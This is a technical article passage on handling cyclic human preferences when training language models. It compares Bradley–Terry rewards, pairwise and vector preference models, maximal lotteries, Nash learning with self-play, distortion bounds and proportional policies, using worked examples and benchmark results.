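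In the example population, the best scores are 0.20 for A over B, 1.73 for B over C and 0.20 for C over A. They reproduce all three win probabilities exactly. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case s(y, z) = r(y) − r(z), so its scores around any loop must add up to zero.

A table of separate scores is of little use by itself, because it has no entry for a response that annotators have never compared. A practical model has to compute the score from the text, and how it does so determines how much computation it needs and which cycles it can represent.

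### Reading both responses together

A pairwise preference model takes the prompt and both responses as a single input and outputs one score for the pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two common versions. One joins the three texts and trains a classifier on the network's final state. The other puts them into a written instruction to answer "1" or "2" and uses the network's score for one of those answers. Because the network processes both responses together, it can in principle learn any pattern of win probabilities.

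Comparing every pair among K responses takes K(K − 1)/2 readings, so the number of readings grows roughly with the square of K. Five responses take 10 readings and a hundred take 4,950. A reward model needs only a hundred readings for a hundred responses, and each reading is shorter.

The order of the two responses also matters, because a language model processes text from left to right. It may favour whichever response comes first, so that swapping the order reverses its prediction. Zhang and colleagues note that shuffling the order during training reduces this problem but does not remove it. A developer can remove it by scoring the pair in both orders and taking half the difference, [f(y, z) − f(z, y)]/2, but this requires running the model twice for each pair.

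### Giving each response a vector

The General Preference Model of Zhang and colleagues reads each response once, as a reward model does, but outputs a vector (a short list of numbers) instead of a single reward. If the vector of y is (a_y, b_y), the score is

s(y, z) = a_y b_z − b_y a_z.

Swapping y and z reverses the sign, a property called skew-symmetry. The predicted preference therefore doesn't depend on the order of the responses, and every response ties with itself.

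The score is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from y to z. A response therefore beats every response whose vector is less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own, and loses to those less than half a turn clockwise.

Rock-paper-scissors needs three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. Put rock at (1, 0), scissors at (−0.5, 0.87) and paper at (−0.5, −0.87). The scores are:

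- rock over scissors: 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87
- scissors over paper: (−0.5) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.5) = 0.87
- paper over rock: (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

Each option beats the next with probability σ(0.87), or about 70%. Shortening all three arrows to length 0.89 lowers this probability to about 2/3, which matches the majorities in Condorcet's example of three equal groups.

The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which each response y has the vector (r(y), 1), so the score of y against z is r(y) − r(z). These vectors all end on one horizontal line above the origin, so they cannot surround the origin as the vectors of a cycle do.

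Longer vectors are made up of pairs of numbers, each pair in its own plane, and the model adds the scores from all the planes. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of 2n numbers can reproduce any win probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 among n responses. Their proof gives each response its own plane. In the plane for y, the first coordinate is 1 for y and 0 for every other response, and the second coordinate of each response z is half the log-odds of y over z. When the model compares y with z, their two planes each contribute half the log-odds of y over z, and the other planes contribute zero.

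In practice, Zhang and colleagues use between two and eight numbers per vector and give every vector a length of 1. Another part of the network, the gate, uses the prompt to set each plane's weight. With only one plane, the fixed length limits which cycles the model can represent. By the sine rule for triangles, when three arrows of equal length form a cycle, each score must be smaller than the sum of the other two. The example population breaks this rule, since 1.73 is more than 0.20 + 0.20. Arrows of unequal length can fit it exactly, for instance with A at (1, 0), B at (−4.32, 0.20) and C at (−4.32, −0.20). Adding a second plane also works, because it can hold part of each vector's length, so the lengths in the first plane can differ.

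### What a single plane cannot represent

*A Theory of Tournament Representations* (Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir, 2021) shows exactly which sets of majority preferences can be represented by arrows of any length in a plane. A set can be represented unless it contains a cycle of three responses and a fourth response that beats all three or loses to all three. The arrows in a cycle of three surround the origin, so no line through the origin has all three on the same side. The fourth response would need such a line, because the arrows it beats all lie on one side of the line through the origin and its own arrow, and the arrows it loses to all lie on the other.

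A single plane cannot represent the majorities if three good answers form a cycle and everyone dislikes a fourth. This could easily happen among a language model's responses.

Four numbers are enough for that case, but the number needed can grow with the number of responses. Rajkumar and colleagues prove that representing every possible set of majorities among n responses takes vectors of at least √n numbers, or ten for a hundred responses. Real data may need far fewer. Rajkumar and colleagues also examined 114 sets of majorities from elections and from surveys about sushi, cars and other subjects, with 5 to 23 options each. Two numbers were enough for 76 of the sets, and four or six were enough for the others with nine options or fewer. Two numbers can also represent an ordinary ranking, so these figures do not show how many of the 76 contained a cycle.

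### Adding a reward to the vectors

The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* introduced in May 2026, outputs both a reward and a vector for each response. With one plane, the score is

s(y, z) = r(y) − r(z) + (a_y b_z − b_y a_z).

In the example population, the rewards are 0 for A, 0.51 for B and −0.51 for C, and three equal arrows are spaced 120 degrees apart, with their length chosen so that each step around the cycle adds 0.71 to the score. The scores are then 0 − 0.51 + 0.71 = 0.20 for A over B, 0.51 + 0.51 + 0.71 = 1.73 for B over C, and −0.51 − 0 + 0.71 = 0.20 for C over A. Equal arrows could not fit this population without the rewards. The sum separates the ranking part from the circulating part, as in the decomposition of Jiang and colleagues, but on the log-odds scale.

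The argument for the extra reward relies on a theorem about a response that beats every member of a cycle. A vector model with two numbers per response cannot represent this case, which also follows from the result of Rajkumar and colleagues, but a model with four can. The proof places the members of the cycle evenly around a circle in one plane and puts the dominant response at the centre, so that plane has no effect on comparisons with it. In the other plane, all the members have the same arrow and the dominant response is a quarter turn clockwise from it, so it beats them all.

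The theorem also states that for any fixed vector length, there is some cycle to which no dominant response can be added. The proof shows this only for one arrangement of the members' vectors, which places them evenly around a circle in the same way in every plane. The score of any new response against the members then rises and falls like a sine wave, so with enough members it must lose to some. But training could move the members' vectors, and the four-number construction represents the same cycle with a response that beats every member. The conclusion does hold for sufficiently complicated sets of majorities, because by the √n bound some of these do not fit in vectors of a given length even without a dominant response.

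A separate reward makes the dominant response easy to represent, since that response's reward only has to exceed the others by more than the largest vector score. A reward is equivalent to a vector of the form (r(y), 1), so a reward plus one plane is a special case of a vector model with four numbers of any size. It can't represent any preferences that the general model can't, so any advantage over that model must come from easier training.

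| Model | Readings for 100 responses | What it can represent |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward | 100 | no cycles |
| Pairwise model | 4,950, or 9,900 in both orders | any majorities |
| Vectors with two numbers | 100 | cycles, but no response that beats or loses to a whole cycle of three |
| Vectors with more numbers | 100 | more patterns as the vectors grow |
| Reward plus two-number vectors | 100 | cycles, including ones with a response that beats or loses to every member |

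The reward can be read as the ranking and the vectors as the cycles only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero for vectors of length 1. The vectors therefore encoded some of the ranking, and their scores would overstate or understate how cyclic the preferences were.

### Models for a fixed list of items

The vector score predates its use with language models. Lee and Chen trace it to the "blade-chest" model, which Chen and Joachims published in 2016 for games. In that model, each player has one vector for attack and another for defence, and a player's score is their attack against the opponent's defence minus the opponent's attack against their defence.

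Lee and Chen's own model puts the log-odds for n players in an n × n skew-symmetric table and limits the table's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, instead of fixing the length of the vectors. This favours tables that short vectors can nearly reproduce, but still allows many weak influences. The fitting problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. Lee and Chen prove that if the share of pairs that have met stays constant and the norm limit grows in proportion to n, quadrupling n halves their bound on the mean squared error of the win probabilities. No method can improve on this rate in general.

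They chose the limit by testing predictions on held-out matches. Relative to the number of players, the best limit was about seven times looser for StarCraft II than for tennis. This fits their finding that allowing intransitivity improved predictions only for StarCraft II.

A mixture of several Bradley–Terry models can also represent a cycle, for the same reason that pooling three groups can create one. Chawla and colleagues fitted a version in which each choice begins by drawing one ranking at random. The choice is then a coin flip with some probability, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry formula for that ranking. Such a mixture cannot represent a three-way cycle in which every majority exceeds 2/3, although a vector model can. On human answers to the runaway-car dilemmas, the fit used the equivalent of about 2.6 equally weighted rankings. This is evidence of disagreement but not of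 a cycle, since groups with different rankings often have transitive majorities.

Both methods estimate separate numbers for each item on a fixed list. They suit a league table of players or language models, but they cannot score a newly written response unless a developer adds a network that computes those numbers from the response's text.

### Results on artificial cycles

Zhang and colleagues tested whether training can find suitable vectors. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI system rated responses for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They picked three responses to a prompt and compared different pairs on different qualities, so that A might beat B on honesty while B beat C on helpfulness. This produced four datasets of 216 to 363 examples, each with cycles from three of the four qualities.

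Zhang and colleagues trained from Gemma-2B-it, a Google model with about two billion parameters, for 50 passes over the data. On other comparisons from the same datasets, the General Preference Model scored 100%, while the Bradley–Terry model scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. No ranking can score above 66.7% on a cycle of three, so three of the four Bradley–Terry results are close to the maximum, although Zhang and colleagues compare them to random guessing.

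*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* added a fourth response that beat the other three on every quality used. Accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75% as the models learned that this response was dominant, which let them get three of the six comparisons right while still guessing on the other three. It then rose towards 100% for the models that learned the cycle. The hybrid model learned the dominant response sooner than a four-number vector model and reached a higher final accuracy. A two-number vector model never learned the cycle, as the theory predicts.

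These experiments show that the models can learn cycles when the data contain them. The researchers made the cycles by switching between an AI system's ratings, so the experiments are not evidence about human preferences.

### Results on standard benchmarks

For the standard benchmarks, both teams fine-tuned Gemma-2B-it and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 comparisons. RewardBench tests whether a model scores the better of two responses higher, and RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether it picks the best of four. The table gives average scores at the best vector length for each model.

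| Base model and test | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, RewardBench (Zhang and colleagues) | 74.9 | 82.3 | not tested |
| Gemma, RewardBench (*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*) | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| Gemma, RewardBench 2 | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| Llama, RewardBench (Zhang and colleagues) | 90.6 | 91.9 | not tested |
| Llama, RewardBench (*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*) | 90.5 | 91.1 | 92.0 |
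| Llama, RewardBench 2 | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

The largest gain, the 7.4 points that Zhang and colleagues report for Gemma, mostly disappears in the later experiment, where the Bradley–Terry model scored five points higher than in theirs and the General Preference Model led by only 1.2. One possible reason is that the later experiment multiplied every model's scores by ten inside the loss, including the Bradley–Terry model's. Zhang and colleagues scaled the General Preference Model's scores in this way but give an unscaled loss for Bradley–Terry.

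The remaining gains are small enough that chance could explain much of them. Choosing the best of several vector lengths by their benchmark scores also favours the vector models, since the Bradley–Terry model had only one attempt.

### Whether the gains come from learned cycles

Neither benchmark tests for cycles. Two responses cannot form a cycle, and when one response out of four is correct, an ordinary reward can rank it first. Learning human cycles, even perfectly, would therefore not directly improve a model's score. It could help indirectly if cycles in the training data distort a Bradley–Terry model's rewards and a model with vectors can represent those cycles without the distortion, but a higher benchmark score could also have other causes.

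RewardBench 2 has a section on ties, where several answers are equally good and a model should score them all above the wrong ones, without large gaps among the good answers. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* presents the hybrid model's lead in this section as evidence that it copes with complex preferences. But the section has only 102 prompts, and the lead over Bradley–Terry amounts to two prompts for Gemma and one for Llama. An ordinary reward can also give equally good answers similar scores.

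The gains over Bradley–Terry might also come from the extra parameters or the components added with them. The vectors add few parameters to a network with billions, but they come with a gate that responds to the prompt and limits on the size of the scores, which may affect training. Removing the gate lowered the RewardBench 2 average of the smaller hybrid model on Gemma by 1.1 points but raised the average of the larger one on Llama by 0.4. Changes like these are about as large as the gains over Bradley–Terry. A fairer comparison would give the Bradley–Terry model the same gate and limits, so that the models differed only in their ability to represent cycles.

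Language models trained with these scores have also shown mixed results. Zhang and colleagues used the two-billion-parameter preference models to train a Llama model, then compared its answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with an AI judge. After three rounds, the Llama model had a win rate of 45.6% when trained with the General Preference Model and 42.1% when trained with Bradley–Terry. Training with the General Preference Model also produced answers that were 17% longer, and after a correction for length its win rate was lower, at 36.1% against 40.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the vectors may better capture the value of comprehensive answers, but the preference model may instead have learned a stronger preference for length, which a single reward can also represent.

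## What should a model do when no response wins?

A preference model that represents a cycle can predict how people would choose between any two responses, but those predictions don't determine which response a language model should give. Whichever of A, B or C the language model gives, a majority of the example population would have preferred a specific alternative. A developer can avoid choosing one arbitrarily by assigning each response a probability.

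### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average by majority margin. Write M(y, z) for the majority margin of y over z. A distribution p is a maximal lottery if

Σ p(y) q(z) M(y, z) ≥ 0

for every distribution q, where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. Halpern and colleagues credit the idea to Germain Kreweras and its systematic development to Peter Fishburn.

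A maximal lottery is an optimal strategy in a two-player game. Each player picks a response without seeing the other's choice. The first player scores the majority margin of their response over the other player's, and the second player scores the negative of that margin. The game is therefore zero-sum, and because its rules treat both players alike, neither can guarantee an average gain. A player who draws from a maximal lottery is guaranteed not to lose on average, and John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that at least one such lottery always exists.

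In the example population, the margins are 0.10 for A over B, 0.70 for B over C and 0.10 for C over A. A lottery that gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c has these average margins:

- against A: 0.10c − 0.10b
- against B: 0.10a − 0.70c
- against C: 0.70b − 0.10a

The lottery's expected margins against A, B and C cannot be negative, so c ≥ b, a ≥ 7c and 7b ≥ a. Together these conditions require a = 7b = 7c. The maximal lottery therefore gives A probability 7/9 and B and C probability 1/9 each.

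The logistic loss ranks B first, but the lottery chooses B only one time in nine. A does well because only C beats it, and C loses so heavily to B that even a small chance of facing B deters a player from choosing C. In any cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. These probabilities are also the sampling weights, given earlier, at which the Borda ranking changes. If opponents were drawn in these proportions, A, B and C would each have a Borda score of one half.

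### When the lottery is a single response

Liu and colleagues prove that, when no two responses tie, a maximal lottery can put all its probability on one response if and only if that response is a Condorcet winner. A maximal lottery must not lose to any other response, so one that always gives y is maximal only if y beats them all. If there is a Condorcet winner, any distribution that sometimes gives another response loses to it on average, so the maximal lottery is unique. For the five people choosing a colour, the maximal lottery always gives blue, whereas the logistic loss ranks red first.

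A lottery that mixes responses must mix at least three. If it mixed only two, a majority would prefer one of them to the other, and always giving the preferred one would beat the mixture.

Liu and colleagues conclude that training towards this target tends to preserve minority preferences, because Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses grows. However, their result on rarity concerns small panels. When a Condorcet winner does exist, the lottery always gives that response, whatever the minority prefers, even if the split between two responses is 51% to 49%. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that reward-based training and maximal lotteries both switch completely from one response to the other when the share preferring the other crosses one half.

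### Nash learning and self-play

Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Nash learning from human feedback in 2023. It takes a model of win probabilities, such as one of the pairwise or vector models described earlier, and trains a policy to do well against its strongest opponent. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that an annotator prefers a response from policy π to one from policy π′. The aim is to find

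max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

A solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing policy alone. The average majority margin is 2P(π ≻ π′) − 1, so without regularization this game is the same as the one above, and its solution is a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use this equivalence to propose replacing reward-based training with Nash learning.

When the responses fit in a table, a standard method called linear programming finds the lottery quickly. A language model can write far too many responses for that, so developers use self-play, in which the model competes against itself. In one common version, round t changes the policy to

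πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ)),

where P(y ≻ πₜ) is the probability that y beats a response from the current policy and η is the step size. This is the update for identity preference optimization in rounds, with the current model as both reference and opponent. As Chen and colleagues showed, it makes the policy circle around the equilibrium of a symmetric cycle and drift away from it.

The average of all the policies does settle. Each policy wins half the time against itself, and the update ensures that no fixed response would have done much better against the same policies over the whole run, so no response can win much more than half the time against their average. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that the average approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T over T rounds if η is proportional to 1/√T. For three responses and a well-chosen η, the textbook bound on an opponent's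 win rate is 1/2 + √(log 3/(2T)). That is 57% after 100 rounds and 51% after 10,000, but 93% after three, and developers typically run only a few rounds. They also usually deploy the latest model, while the guarantee covers only the average.

Practical versions penalise both players for moving away from the reference model, and this changes the target. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, write the first player's payoff as

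E[M(y, z)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref),

where π generates y, π′ generates z and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the example population and a reference model that gives each response one third of the time, the equilibrium changes as follows.

| Penalty λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 11% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 36% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 45% | 15% |

B overtakes A when λ exceeds about 0.22. Under a strong penalty the opponent stays close to the reference model, so the best policy favours responses with a high win rate against the reference model's responses. This win rate is the Borda score with opponents drawn from the reference model. Heavily regularized Nash learning can therefore favour the same response as the logistic loss.

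### Tests of self-play

The largest recent gains provide little evidence on whether acting on cycles helps. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* compared preference models by using each to train a language model through self-play. After three rounds, the language model scored 46.8% on Arena-Hard when trained with the hybrid of a reward and vectors, 42.1% with the General Preference Model and 40.9% with a Bradley–Terry reward. Because all three runs used self-play, they do not show whether self-play beats ordinary reward maximisation.

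The hybrid run also used a schedule that favoured the ranking over the cycles. In round t, it multiplied the reward part of the score by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. Over the three rounds, the reward multipliers were therefore 2, 1.71 and 1.58, and the cyclic multipliers were 0, 0.29 and 0.42. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the model trained with this schedule reached a length-corrected win rate of 44.75%, slightly above the 43.0% reached when both parts kept their full weight throughout.

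Kim and colleagues compared the two targets more directly, using the rankings that 1,297 people gave to 20 films. They drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons in each run and measured how often people preferred a policy's film to one drawn uniformly at random. The rate was 77.8% for reward-based training and 77.1% for Nash learning. This measure favours reward-based training because it is the Borda score, which that method maximises when unrestricted. The gap was still less than one percentage point, which suggests that the two methods mostly chose equally popular films.

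### Average utility

We can also compare the methods by the average utility of their answers. Pairwise choices do not reveal utilities, so every method can fall short of the highest achievable average. Gölz and colleagues measure this shortfall by distortion, the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 2 means that a method may achieve only half of what was possible.

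They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses y over z with probability σ(k[u(y) − u(z)]). The number k, which is the same for everyone, sets how closely choices follow utilities. If k is 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. Each person thus follows a Bradley–Terry model, but people may want entirely different things, so their pooled choices need not follow one. The bounds below depend on

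D(k) = (k/2) · (1 + e⁻ᵏ)/(1 − e⁻ᵏ),

which is about k/2 when k is large. They assume unlimited comparisons.

| Method | Worst case with no limit on the policy | Worst case when the policy must stay near the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least D(k) | at least D(k) |
| Nash learning | D(k) | D(k) |
| Reward-based training (Borda) | above D(k), at most D(k)² | can grow exponentially with k |

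At k = 5, D(k) is 2.53 and its square is 6.42. For large k, the distortion of Borda's rule is at least about k, which is twice that of Nash learning.

A simple example shows why no method can do better than D(k). Suppose k is 5 and 2.5% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 97.5% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The few strong preferences for A balance the many weak ones against it, so choices between any two responses split almost evenly. A has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other response, but the choices don't distinguish it from the rest.

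The proof for Nash learning uses the equilibrium directly. Write U for average utility, L = 1/4 for the slope of the logistic curve at its centre, and ℓ = [σ(k) − 1/2]/k for its average slope between 0 and k. The curve flattens as utility differences grow, and it follows that

P(y ≻ z) − 1/2 ≤ k[L · U(y) − ℓ · U(z)].

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. So the left side of the inequality is at least zero on average when y comes from the Nash policy and z from the highest-utility policy. This means the highest-utility policy has at most L/ℓ = D(k) times the Nash policy's average utility. The corresponding proof for Borda's rule compares responses through their average opponents, so it uses the inequality twice, which squares the factor.

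The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the policy chooses between. In the construction of Gölz and colleagues, annotators mostly compare A and B with a third response, C, and the reward learned from those comparisons is higher for the worse of A and B. The reference model almost never writes C, so the policy has to choose between A and B using that reward. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared responses come from the reference model, as in the standard pipeline.

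A method with a better worst case can still do worse for some populations. If everyone in the example population values their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0, always giving B yields an average utility of 0.65, while the maximal lottery yields 0.50. Since these people have fixed rankings, k is unlimited and the theorem gives no guarantee for either method.

A good average does not protect every group either. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people to simulate one comparison per person. They measured distortion within six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, by comparing each group's utility with that of its own best lottery. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.28 for Nash learning, compared with 1.12 for a coffee chosen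 uniformly at random. Nash learning raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups.

Their own method gives different groups different lotteries, which reduced the worst-group figure to 1.08. If a developer knows enough about users to do this, much of the conflict disappears. In the example population, a model that could tell the four groups apart could give everyone their favourite.

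### Objections to lotteries

A lottery may give different answers to two people who ask the same question, or to one person who asks it twice. In the example, it gives C one time in nine, although 85% prefer B to C. Its guarantee applies to averages over many draws, but each user sees only one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reply that reward-based training also makes an arbitrary choice in a symmetric cycle, because the response the model favours depends on accidents of training. A deliberate lottery at least reflects the disagreement. That reply is convincing for a question about favourite colours, but much less so for legal advice, where people may need a consistent answer. Drawing once for each user and keeping the result would prevent contradictions within a conversation, but different users could still get different answers.

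Lotteries handle exact copies well. Eight identical versions of B would share the same 1/9 between them. With eight paraphrases of B, the logistic loss instead ranks A first. But Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change a lottery no matter how close they are to the original. Suppose 50.1% prefer A to B, so the lottery always gives A. If someone then adds B′, a slightly better wording of B that 50.1% prefer to A and most prefer to B, the lottery always gives B′ instead.

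Sampling error can have the same effect. With 101 labels on each pair in the example population, each of the two 55% majorities has about a 16% chance of appearing reversed. If either is reversed, the sample has an apparent Condorcet winner and the estimated lottery always gives that response. This happens in about 29% of samples. The logistic loss would put B first in more than 99% of samples, because it depends on Borda scores, which are far apart in this example.

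Self-play requires the developer to generate several responses to each prompt in every round and compare them with one another, while a reward model can score each response separately. Large steps can also push a response's probability almost to zero, as happened to C in the earlier calculation for repeated training. Smaller steps reduce this risk but require more rounds.

### Answering in proportion to support

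Kim and colleagues propose that a model should give each response about as often as people rank it first. Pairwise data do not reveal first choices, but they do limit them. If 55% prefer C to A, then at most 45% can have A as their favourite. In general, the share who rank y first is at most

u(y) = min over z of P(y ≻ z),

the response's win probability against its strongest opponent. Their policy gives each response with probability u(y)/Σu.

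In the example population, u is 0.45 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.15 for C. The policy gives A and B 43% of the time each and C 14%, close to the first-choice shares of 40%, 45% and 15%. When the five people choose a colour, the policy gives blue 60% of the time and red 40%, which matches their first choices exactly. If support for one of two options rises from 49% to 51%, the policy's share for that option rises by two percentage points instead of the policy reversing.

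The method guarantees that each response gets at least 1/Σu of its fair share, or 95% in the example. The guarantee weakens when there are many close competitors, because people with different first choices can produce the same pairwise data. Kim and colleagues prove that no method using only those data can guarantee more than 2/n of the fair share for every population, where n is the number of responses. With 100 responses, the limit is 2%. The guarantee also covers only first choices, so a response that everyone ranks second is guaranteed nothing.

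Proportionality conflicts with always giving the Condorcet winner, since the supporters of any other response would then get nothing. Kim and colleagues compromise by multiplying each u(y) by exp(m · u(y)) before rescaling. As m grows, the policy concentrates on the response whose worst defeat is mildest, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

On the film rankings, the proportional policy gave every group's favourite at least 49% of its fair share, while reward-based training and Nash learning gave some groups' favourites nothing. However, it lowered the win rate against a random film from about 77% to 60%. The proportional policy was also harder to manipulate. When one group misreported its rankings, its favourite gained an average of 6.1 percentage points under reward-based training and 1.2 under Nash learning, but less than 0.1 under a mildly sharpened version of the proportional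 policy.

The advantage was less clear in a language model with three billion parameters. Kim and colleagues trained it on preferences between writing styles, using GPT-4.1 to choose between responses. The proportional version gave each style at least 50% of its fair share, compared with 38% for DPO. Its win rate against the original model was 84.0%, compared with 84.8% for DPO. When the preferences were between answers for users with different levels of expertise, the minimum shares were 14% for the proportional version and 13% for DPO. GPT-4.1 also classified the responses, so classification errors may have obscured differences between the methods.

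### Keeping several objectives apart

Some cycles arise because a judge has to combine several qualities into one verdict. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked an AI judge to compare responses to 100 prompts, using either a whole checklist at once or one item at a time. Judging one item at a time produced fewer cycles but did not eliminate them. A developer who judges the items separately also has to decide what counts as doing well on all of them.

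They start from the Blackwell winner, named after the mathematician David Blackwell. It is the policy that does best when an opponent may choose both the rival policy and the objective used to compare the two. This is a maximal lottery when there is only one objective, but with several, the minimax theorem no longer holds, so it matters who moves first.

Suppose everyone finds response y more accurate than z, and z more concise than y. If the model commits first and gives y half the time, an opponent can choose accuracy as the criterion and always answer y. The model then wins only a quarter of the time, counting a tie as half a win, and no other mixture guarantees more. If the opponent had to commit first, the model could copy its policy and win half the time. The usual argument for self-play depends on the model's guaranteed win rate being the same in either order.

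Training a separate opponent to find the model's weakest point would be too expensive for large models. Zhang and colleagues instead penalise the opponent for moving away from the reference model. For a given objective, the best opponent then has a known formula,

π′(z) ∝ π_ref(z) · exp(−P(π ≻ z)/β),

which makes a response more likely the better it does against the current model. Their algorithm, PROSPER, estimates this opponent by reweighting samples from the reference model. For each prompt it finds the checklist item on which the model does worst, and then it trains the model to improve on that item.

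Zhang and colleagues tested PROSPER on a language model with seven billion parameters. Their baseline used the same optimizer but combined the checklist scores into one reward with fixed weights. They also tested PROSPER with a single joint verdict and with the untrained reference model as a fixed opponent. The table shows win rates in percent, as judged by another AI model.

| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
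|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 42.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| Single weighted reward | 42.5 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER, one joint verdict | 44.2 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER, fixed opponent | 47.6 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER, full version | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

The full version beat the single reward by 6.7 points on Arena-Hard and 14 on AlpacaEval. A version trained against a fixed opponent achieved 5.1 of the 6.7 points and 9.8 of the 14, so most of the gain did not require an opponent that adapts to the model. Cycles among responses cannot affect training against a fixed opponent, because each response has only one win probability on each checklist item. The single-reward baseline also scored each response in isolation, whereas PROSPER's judge compared responses in pairs, which may explain part of the difference.

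Training on the worst item on a checklist is also a substantive choice. It protects a requirement that a weighted average might sacrifice, but it lets a trivial item drive training as easily as an important one. The developer still has to decide what belongs on the checklist.

### When one reward is enough

The harm from ignoring a cycle depends on how strong the cycle is. In a cycle of three, each answer loses to one other, and the safest single answer is the one that loses by the smallest margin. That margin is 10 points in the example population, where 55% would prefer a particular alternative if the model always gave A, or if it always gave B. A lottery removes this disadvantage, but it makes answers random and training more complicated. The case for a lottery is stronger with Condorcet's three equal groups, where each fixed answer has an alternative that two thirds would prefer.

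Many cycles do not affect which response is best. Zhang and colleagues count prompts with a cycle separately from prompts without a Condorcet winner, because a cycle may involve only weak responses. If there is a Condorcet winner, a maximal lottery chooses it despite the cycle, and a reward can also rank it first. The election and Chatbot Arena evidence described earlier suggests that strong cycles are uncommon.

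When a question has a correct answer, a majority cycle is a sign of error, and randomising over it would mean deliberately giving some wrong answers. Collecting more labels or using a better judge would help more. A reward is also easier to inspect, and developers can use it to filter data or pick the best of several responses without training another policy.

A developer can keep a single reward without keeping the Borda ranking. If majority preferences form a ranking and there are enough labels to reveal it, training on the majority vote for each pair leads to the Condorcet winner without a game or self-play.
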